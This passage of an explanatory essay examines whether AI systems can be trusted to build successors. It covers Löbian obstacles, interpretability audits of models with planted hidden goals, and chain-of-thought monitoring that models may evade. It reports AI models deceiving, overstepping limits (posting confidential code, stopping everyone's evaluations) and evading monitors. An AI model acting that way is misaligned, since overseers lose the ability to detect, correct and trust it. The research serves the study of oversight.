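Suppose Mark 1 uses *T*₂ and designs Mark 2 to use *T*₁. Mark 1 can approve Mark 2 because Mark 2 will do only what *T*₁ proves safe, and *T*₂ includes the assumption that *T*₁ is right. In the same way, Mark 2 can approve a Mark 3 that uses *T*₀. But Mark 3 can't approve a Mark 4 that is identical except for a faster processor, because *T*₀ doesn't prove that *T*₀ is right. Mark 3 could approve only a successor that used a theory even weaker than *T*₀.

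This is the Löbian obstacle. Mark 3 may be the best of the three at engineering, with faster hardware and better proof search, but it can justify fewer handovers than Mark 1 could. The builders could start with *T*₁₀₀₀ to allow a thousand handovers, but a program that rewrote itself once a second would use those up in about 17 minutes.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard made a more basic objection. An agent's proofs about the world depend on the probabilities it started with and on what it has observed, so he thought they were no more reliable than statistical calculations. He is right about physical events such as rain getting into the tank. But he accepts that agents can prove mathematical statements without observing anything, and many facts about Mark 2's code are purely mathematical.

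### Ways round the obstacle

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can change any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it proves that the change will increase its expected utility. It will therefore miss any good change that it can't prove to be good. It also needs accurate axioms about its hardware and surroundings. The Löbian obstacle can return when a proposed new version would act on proofs from the same axioms, because the machine may then have to show that those proofs can be trusted.

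Builders can avoid the obstacle by keeping part of the system fixed, such as the gate on the water tank. The proof about the gate covers any AI, so it still holds however often Mark 1 rewrites everything else. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver similarly suggested letting a successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that if every change a program makes to itself must come with a proof, people can prove things about the whole system even though it keeps changing.

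This seems to me the best available answer for a machine whose builders control everything it can affect. The machine never has to prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy, because people have already checked the part that matters. But that part is fixed, so it can't improve, and a superintelligence might find a way to act without going through it, as Mark 1 would if it built Mark 2 on somebody else's computer.

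Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a chain of agents that could act independently. Weaver notes that their paper contains two constructions in which every agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. One method from this research, parametric polymorphism, weakens an agent's trust in its successor just enough to avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. The agent's theory contains a whole number *k* but doesn't give its value. The theory assumes that if *k* is above zero and it proves something about *k*, then the same is true of *k* − 1, which is weaker than assuming that everything it proves is true.

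Suppose Mark 1's goal is that the tank won't overflow in the next *k* minutes. It controls the valve for one minute and then hands over to Mark 2, which acts only if it can prove that the tank won't overflow in the *k* minutes after that. Mark 1 can't assume that this is true, but it can assume that the tank won't overflow in the next *k* − 1 minutes. If it has proved its own minute safe, the total is

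1 + (*k* − 1) = *k* minutes,

which is its goal. (If *k* is zero, there is nothing to prove.) Mark 2 can use the same theory and the same argument to approve Mark 3, so the theories don't get weaker.

People can confirm from outside that the assumption about *k* is reasonable. It has no effect when *k* is 0, it is correct for 1 if the theory is correct for 0, and so on up to any number they like. The machine can't complete this argument for itself, or Löb's theorem would apply again. The method also needs a goal that an agent can count down, so it suits a goal like never letting a tank overflow better than one like making people's lives go well.

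A system that lets agents trust themselves too easily has a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually, and each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. If the agent trusts that proof, it doesn't need to press the button today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses it.

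Some researchers hoped to avoid the limits Löb's theorem imposes by using probability instead of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, as long as it never claims to know them exactly. If it gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it can be certain that the probability lies in that range. Their proof shows that such an assignment exists but doesn't show how a computer could calculate it. Fallenstein later found that a version of the procrastination paradox also arises in this approach. Soares and Fallenstein therefore warn against dismissing these problems as quirks of formal logic.

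In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm called logical induction. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves the probabilities as it runs. The probabilities work like prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements. They adjust so that no betting pattern can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm gives a statement a 50 per cent chance today, but receives information that it will later give it 80 per cent, it raises its current estimate to about 80 per cent. This is a reasonable kind of trust in a better-informed successor, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

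But logical induction takes far too long to run on anything except tiny examples. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. It could eventually be right about nearly everything and still be wrong about an important rewrite. It is also a theory of belief, so it doesn't explain how an agent should choose actions or keep its goals.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal notes, considers an agent that may be slightly wrong about which action its future self will judge best. The notes argue that this error carries over to the agent's judgment of a self-modification without growing. If the agent misjudges its future self by at most 0.01 units of utility, for example, this adds at most 0.01 to the error in its judgment of the modification. But the notes say that this alone doesn't guarantee tiling, and that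 the error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns to predict its smarter future self.

### Gandhi's reason for staying good

*Creating Friendly AI* gives an informal argument that makes all this look less urgent. Yudkowsky argued that designers shouldn't try to keep a self-modifying AI from changing its goals, because if it no longer wants to be Friendly, they have already failed. They should aim instead for an AI that sees bad changes as bad. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but he cared about people and knew they would get hurt if he did. Similarly, a Friendly AI could rewrite its goals, but it would not want to give itself unfriendly ones, because doing so would be an unfriendly act.

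This is a good reason to expect an agent to try to keep its goals, but it applies equally to Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to count grains of sand. It is therefore more important to get the goals right before the AI can defend them.

An AI that wants to keep its goals could still change them by accident. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, but he might take it if it were labelled as a headache remedy. An AI that rewrites its own planning code has to know whether the change will affect its goals, which is the question tiling research tries to answer. Yudkowsky pointed out that a seed AI, unlike a human, can read its own source code, so it could find and remove a prejudice that its programmers had left there by accident. But it would be judging the code with the same mind that contained the prejudice.

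Small changes are harder to notice than a murder pill. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, and an AI that has lost its goal never gets it back. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that it still has the goal is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would correct its own errors, and if it did, the real figure could be much better. Self-correction works for errors that leave the AI still wanting to correct them, but an AI that has come to care a little less about people may not see that change as an error.

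A goal can also stop making sense when an AI learns more about the world. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine built to make diamond, which its designers define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its model of the world may no longer contain anything that matches the atoms in the definition. Even if it were committed to keeping its goal, it would have to decide what the goal now means. "Person" is much vaguer than "diamond", and an AI meant to protect people might have to decide whether the word covers a copy of someone's brain in a computer.

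Yudkowsky didn't claim that the Gandhi argument settled the matter. He expected a Friendly AI's philosophy to change and improve, and said that whether people could know the AI would stay Friendly was a different question. He wrote that his whole book was, in a sense, about that question.

### What AI companies do now

Companies already use AI to help build its successors. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of this work its Claude models do. The figures use a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. At AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI would find a problem, solve it, test the solution and put it into use without any human involvement. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.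 "Leads" means AL4, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

These figures are rough. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each was. The ratings could be too high or too low. Anthropic's earlier evidence was also weak. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. It thought a survey of Anthropic's staff showed little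 about the overall risk, and said the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, Claude isn't the kind of seed AI that Yudkowsky described. People choose the goals of the research and supervise it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so people are still checking at least some of the work. Claude also doesn't rewrite its own code the way Mark 1 would. It helps people train another neural network, whose behaviour comes largely from training rather than from code a programmer wrote.

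But nobody proves that the new network will have the goals its builders want, and no tiling theorem applies to it. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring the AI agents that do the work. In August, about 30,000 of them were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions the company analysed. Another system looks for problems afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and sending around 50 of them to people. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff.

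Researchers who build self-modifying programs have also replaced proof with testing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues studied AI agents that write software and edit their own code. Earlier projects had concentrated on the versions with the highest scores on programming tests, assuming that these would also produce the best successors. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's test score was a poor guide to how well it would improve itself, so they proposed a measure inspired by the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Their finding is a reason not to assume that AI systems with good goals will produce successors with good goals.

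A monitor on the agents doing the research can catch one that tries to break into a server. It is less likely to catch one that mislabels a few thousand training examples, because each edit may look like ordinary work and the harm may show up only in the network trained on those examples. People would have to examine that network to find out whether it has acquired the wrong goals.

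## Whether trained networks can be understood well enough to be judged

Anyone who opens a trained network's files to look for its goals will find only numbers. The argument for trusting a design assumes that an inspector can find the criterion behind the machine's choices, as she could in the satnav program. Programmers write code for today's AI models, but the important part of that code is a procedure for adjusting the numbers, and the numbers produce the behaviour.

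A network with a single number, *w*, shows how the training procedure works. The network multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 2, and the correct output for an input of 3 is 9. The network gives 6, so the squared error is 9. The procedure calculates that raising *w* would reduce this error at a rate of 18 per unit, and with a step size of 0.01 it raises *w* by 0.18 to 2.18. The network now gives 6.54, which is closer to 9. A large language model has billions of such numbers. Its developers repeat the step on a huge amount of text until the model is good at predicting the next word, then adjust it further by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or writes down what each one is for.

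The developers write down a target, such as a smaller error or a higher reward. That target determines how training changes the model, but the model may aim at something else when it acts. A woman who gives her dog a biscuit whenever it sits knows what she rewarded, but not whether the dog wants to please her or wants biscuits. She may not find out until a stranger uses a biscuit to lure it away.

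Yudkowsky and Soares call trained networks "grown, not crafted". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes this as one of the core sources of danger in their argument. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, a companion page to their book, they add that AIs run as code on computers but break many assumptions people make about human inventions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the description but is more hopeful about its implications. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares a developer to a gardener, who chooses the species, the water and the trellis but can't predict the exact shape of the plant. He thinks people can learn to look inside a network after it has been trained. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably detect a tendency to lie or seek power, and he bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten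 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Amodei also feared that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive first, as early as 2026 or 2027.

### Finding a concept among the numbers

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A natural first step is to check what each entry in the list, or neuron, responds to. This worked fairly well in models that recognise images, where researchers found a car-detecting neuron that checked for wheels underneath. But Amodei writes that most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

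A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose it has two neurons and three concepts: cars, cats and cheese. It can give them the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. A later layer can test for cars by reading only the first neuron, which is 1 if the text is about cars and −0.5 if it is about cats or cheese. If the text is about a cat in a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the test gives only 0.5. This works well as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call it superposition, and it explains why someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responded to all three concepts.

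To separate the concepts, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large set of directions, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and tries to rebuild each list of activations, *h*, from a few of them:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where most of the *a*'s are zero for any given word. Each direction is a feature. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers, or another AI, read the passages in which a feature is most active and then give it a label. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3 per cent of them.

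A feature's label is still only a guess, because a feature labelled "deception" might be active both when a model lies and when it summarises a spy novel. Researchers therefore trace what the feature does by calculating how much a small change in it would alter later features and the model's answer. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature activates "Austin".

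Researchers test this account by intervening in the model's computation. If the account is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" halfway through should change the answer to Sacramento. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Such tests show that a feature can affect behaviour, but not that it has the same effect at its normal strength or that the model has no other way of producing the behaviour.

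### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

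*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, later word) / ∂*h*(this layer, this word).

The Jacobian lens, as Gurnee and colleagues call it, multiplies a layer's activations by *J* and applies the model's last step to score every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model likely to say at some point. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can try the method.

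Gurnee and colleagues also showed that these unspoken words affect what the model does. When the researchers suppressed the words, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, which is much better evidence that they were responsible for it than a label alone would be.

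They also tried the lens on two models that had learned to misbehave. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in a model that catered to the biases of the programs rewarding it. An inspector who saw "secretly" would have good reason to look further, but she would not know what the model was keeping secret or why. The researchers had the advantage of already knowing what was wrong with both models.

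The lens can also miss things. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of a model's features lie outside the part it reads, so it might miss bad behaviour that happens automatically, without becoming something the model could describe.

### Hunting for a planted goal

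Researchers can test these tools fairly by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Amodei describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a "red team" gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" investigated. More than one blue team found the fault, and some of them made good use of interpretability. But an experiment on a single altered model can't show how often such searches would succeed, or how much interpretability contributed to the success.

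In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the search on 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. Each model was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. The investigator was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. In each attempt, it questioned the model at length and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

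With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. Instead of chatting with the model, the tool had it continue raw text from a wide variety of openings written by a helper AI. The tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

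Tools that used the activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

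These are poor results for interpretability, though the investigator was partly responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often underused a tool, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. A more capable investigator might do much better with the same tools. In other ways the experiment was easier than a real audit. The investigator knew there was something to find, and the researchers could check its guesses against the answer. If a real inspector made ten guesses about a new model, nobody could tell her which was right, or whether any were.

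Anthropic has used similar tools on models whose faults nobody planted. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks.) The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a* of the summary describes occasions when the model did things its users hadn't wanted. Once it posted confidential code publicly, and another time someone asked it to stop a single evaluation and it stopped everybody's.

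Features connected with concealment were active during these episodes, and the summary concludes that the model was aware its actions were deceptive. The features can't establish this, because they could also be active in a model that was considering concealment and deciding against it. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to finish its users' tasks and had no hidden goal. This may well be right, but the same features could be active in a model with a hidden goal, so the judgement needs other evidence too.

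*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of the evaluation of a later model. It describes the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One reason is that the AIs doing the evaluation came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated, so they might have agreed because they shared a mistake.

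### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's computations step by step. He used to believe that a deceptive AI could fake its words much more easily than its internal workings, so interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful systems highly reliable. He gave up this view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He thought people were holding tests of behaviour to a strict standard while overlooking equally serious faults in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss concepts, so failing to find a mechanism for deception doesn't show that there isn't one.

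One of his readers suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could get round the last problem by running only that part, leaving any deception behind in the other 0.1 per cent. Another reader replied that no explanation so far seemed to cover more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny piece of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that a feature may carry information its label leaves out, so researchers could copy the deception into their new model without noticing. He also didn't know what might emerge when a great many small, individually sensible rules worked together.

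A more optimistic reader thought that much less understanding would be enough. On this view, a capable AI with consistent goals will either fake good behaviour or help its makers correct it, so they need to know only whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. Measuring this would be far easier, but it would miss harm that involves no deception. As someone else in the discussion pointed out, a search for hostile thoughts would not detect an AI that locked people up for what it considered their own good.

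A better argument for continuing to examine models' internal workings is that companies have put less pressure on them than on what models say. Companies work hard to train models to sound friendly, so friendly words are weak evidence, and the internal workings may be more revealing. This advantage will last only while companies avoid training models to look good when inspected with these tools. If developers train a model until the Jacobian lens shows "honest", as Gurnee and colleagues did indirectly, the word becomes weaker evidence than it would have been before.

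Nanda hasn't given up on the field, though the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised his view of its most ambitious vision as "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that his team had stopped trying to understand models completely and was choosing work whose value it could test on current models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple formulas that score a model's activations for one property, such as dishonesty. Researchers fit a probe to examples they have already labelled.

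Probes take little compute, and one of Nanda's readers said that a probe from the research group Apollo had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Even a probe that wrongly flagged only one honest answer in a hundred would leave a company with 10,000 false alarms to sort through for every million honest answers it checked. Nanda therefore wants a mixture of methods, inside and outside the model, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

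### Reading what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it without a sparse autoencoder.

A language model's written reasoning can be informative because an ordinary model passes each word through a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results in the text and read them back, as a child doing long multiplication writes down the carried digits. On an easy problem, the model can reach its answer before it writes anything, and the reasoning that follows may have little to do with how the answer was produced. The critic of the Opus 4.8 system card also points out that a monitor can't catch reasoning that never appears in the text.

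Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise the model whenever its reasoning looks bad, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. People had already worried about this kind of loss. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

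OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also judged Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning would receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

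The design of future models may weaken this source of evidence further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which can pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. They therefore have less need to write down intermediate results. The experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Tools like the Jacobian lens would then be more important. But Gurnee and colleagues studied a single pass through the layers, and their results may not carry over to a network that loops.

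### What an inspector would need to know

How much of a network an inspector has to understand depends on what she wants to claim. She needs to be able to detect a concept reliably before she can claim that it was active when a model did something. To claim that the concept caused the action, she has to change the concept and see the action change. Researchers in 2026 can do both for some concepts in some models.

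A claim about what a model is trying to do needs more evidence, because it covers situations an auditor hasn't examined. Suppose a model buys office supplies, and she suspects it is secretly trying to favour one supplier. If she has found that goal in the network, she should be able to predict which new orders will go to the supplier, including some where it charges more. If she edits the goal to name another company, the orders should move there, while the model's arithmetic and grammar stay the same. Evidence like this, across many varied orders, would justify saying that the model is trying to favour the supplier. Current methods are a long way from providing it routinely. In AuditBench, even with the best tool, a list of ten guesses left out the planted behaviour about two times in five.

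She would need still more to say that the model has no harmful goal. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of one, and uses a method that finds such goals 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that a harmful goal is there falls only to

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

With a method that found 99.9 per cent of such goals, the chance would fall to about one in 9,000. She couldn't count on reaching that level by repeating the weaker method. Eight searches would be enough if its misses were independent (0.42^8 ≈ 0.001), but they aren't, because a method that misses one kind of goal once will probably miss it again. In AuditBench, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in only 17. The 58 per cent figure comes from behaviours that researchers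 planted in a model far less capable than a superintelligence, which might be able to arrange its own workings to defeat the search.

A network may also have no single goal to find. Its behaviour may come from thousands of habits that usually favour the same actions. An inspector who had found them all would still have to work out which would prevail in a new situation, and the only practical way to do that might be to run the model.

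## Whether tests on earlier systems foretell the next one

Running a model shows how it behaves, but its builders also want to know how the next model will behave. Until that model exists, most of their evidence comes from earlier ones.

The best case for trusting that evidence rests on how companies build AI, as a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trained by similar methods. If superintelligence arrives this way, as seems likely, people can forecast one model at a time instead of forecasting a superintelligence from a chatbot. After building each model, they can compare it with the forecast and correct their methods before the next. Before satellites, sailors crossed oceans similarly. They estimated their position from their speed and heading, and corrected the estimate whenever they sighted a known headland, which kept errors from accumulating from week to week.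 This approach doesn't require anyone to read a network's goals or write a perfect specification.

Tests on earlier systems can predict the next one's behaviour only if what they measure changes fairly smoothly from one system to the next. The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which the next system will work, because outside those conditions there are no earlier results to go by.

### Predicting the loss

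Forecasters have done best with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a loss of *L* typically gives the correct next word a probability of about e^(−*L*), so a lower loss is better. Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, or compute, in training. They call such a regularity a scaling law. A common version is

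*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is the compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

Suppose a company trains three small models. The second uses ten times as much compute as the first, the third uses a hundred times as much, and their losses are 3, 2.6 and 2.28. The loss fell by 0.4 and then by 0.32, so the second drop was 80 per cent of the first. If every further tenfold increase in compute brings a drop 80 per cent as large as the one before, the drops will add up to 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, and the loss will approach 1. Counting the smallest model's compute as 1, the law is *L*(*C*) = 2*C*^(−0.097) + 1. For a model with a million times that compute, it predicts

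2 × 0.8^6 + 1 ≈ 1.52.

That model should typically give the right word a probability of about 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best small model. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third loss had been 2.30 instead of 2.28, the same calculation would have given a predicted loss of 1.68.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

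Someone who can predict a model's loss, and so knows that it will give the right word a probability of 22 per cent, still can't tell whether it could design a virus. OpenAI therefore also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

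These forecasts deserve credit because OpenAI made them before it knew the results. But the method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, since nobody can extrapolate from scores that are all zero. It is therefore least useful for the abilities that would worry people most, which are those no earlier system has shown. OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when the outcome suggests otherwise. Larger models had been doing worse at this, but GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

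### Abilities that appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones have it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the tests. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of getting each step right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. Scoring only completed tasks would make steady progress on the steps look like a sudden jump from almost nothing.

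According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer. A model that gives the right answer 40 per cent and three wrong ones 20 per cent each will choose correctly. If the right answer rises to 45 per cent but one wrong answer rises to 50 per cent, the model will choose wrongly.

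Better scoring therefore makes some leaps predictable, but they can still do harm. A bank that fears a ten-step theft cares about completed thefts, and the share of attempts that succeed still rises from almost none to most within a couple of generations of models. Better scoring also doesn't remove every leap. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple law. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a usable trend.

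Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared some tasks and training data. On a test of common sense, the scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices. A published scaling law may therefore not hold for a new model. But the researchers used existing data, much of it from small models, and they acknowledge that better techniques may fix some of these problems. Forecasts of average performance across many tasks might also be more accurate than forecasts for any single task.

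Developers' work after the main training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, but that later training can give models with similar compute very different abilities. It therefore estimates what the best models can achieve at a given level of compute, rather than how a particular model will score. This is often the more useful forecast for safety, because people preparing for a dangerous ability need to know how soon any model might have it.

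### Rare answers

A forecast of a model's abilities doesn't show how it will behave. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict behaviour that a model had never shown in testing. A developer may test a model on a thousand questions and then release it to people who ask it billions. Even if the model fails none of the thousand, that result is consistent with about three million failures in a billion questions.

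Their method gets more information out of each question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a dangerous answer for each test question, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of questions. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability one would expect for the worst of *n* questions, they found that roughly

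−log *Q*(*n*) = *kn*^(−*s*),

where *k* and *s* are positive constants. They estimated these from the ten riskiest questions in the test and used them to predict the worst question in a much larger number.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 0.03 per cent chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1.8 per cent chance. The left-hand side of the formula is then about 8 for the first and 4 for the second (using natural logarithms). If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of 10,000 will have a 14 per cent chance, and the worst of 100,000 a 37 per cent chance. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would probably see nothing wrong.

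Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with questions meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any one of up to 90,000 questions would succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute difference was less than two percentage points. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

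They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each giving it the role of an assistant in business, medicine or another field, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the most important cases, where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad choice the more likely one.

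This is an advance on counting failures. But it uses a small test of a model to predict how that same model will behave in wide use, when asked the same kinds of questions, and the researchers never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000. They note that real users may ask different things and that hostile users will adapt. To forecast the next model's behaviour, someone would have to know how *k* and *s* change when a company trains a new model.

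### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

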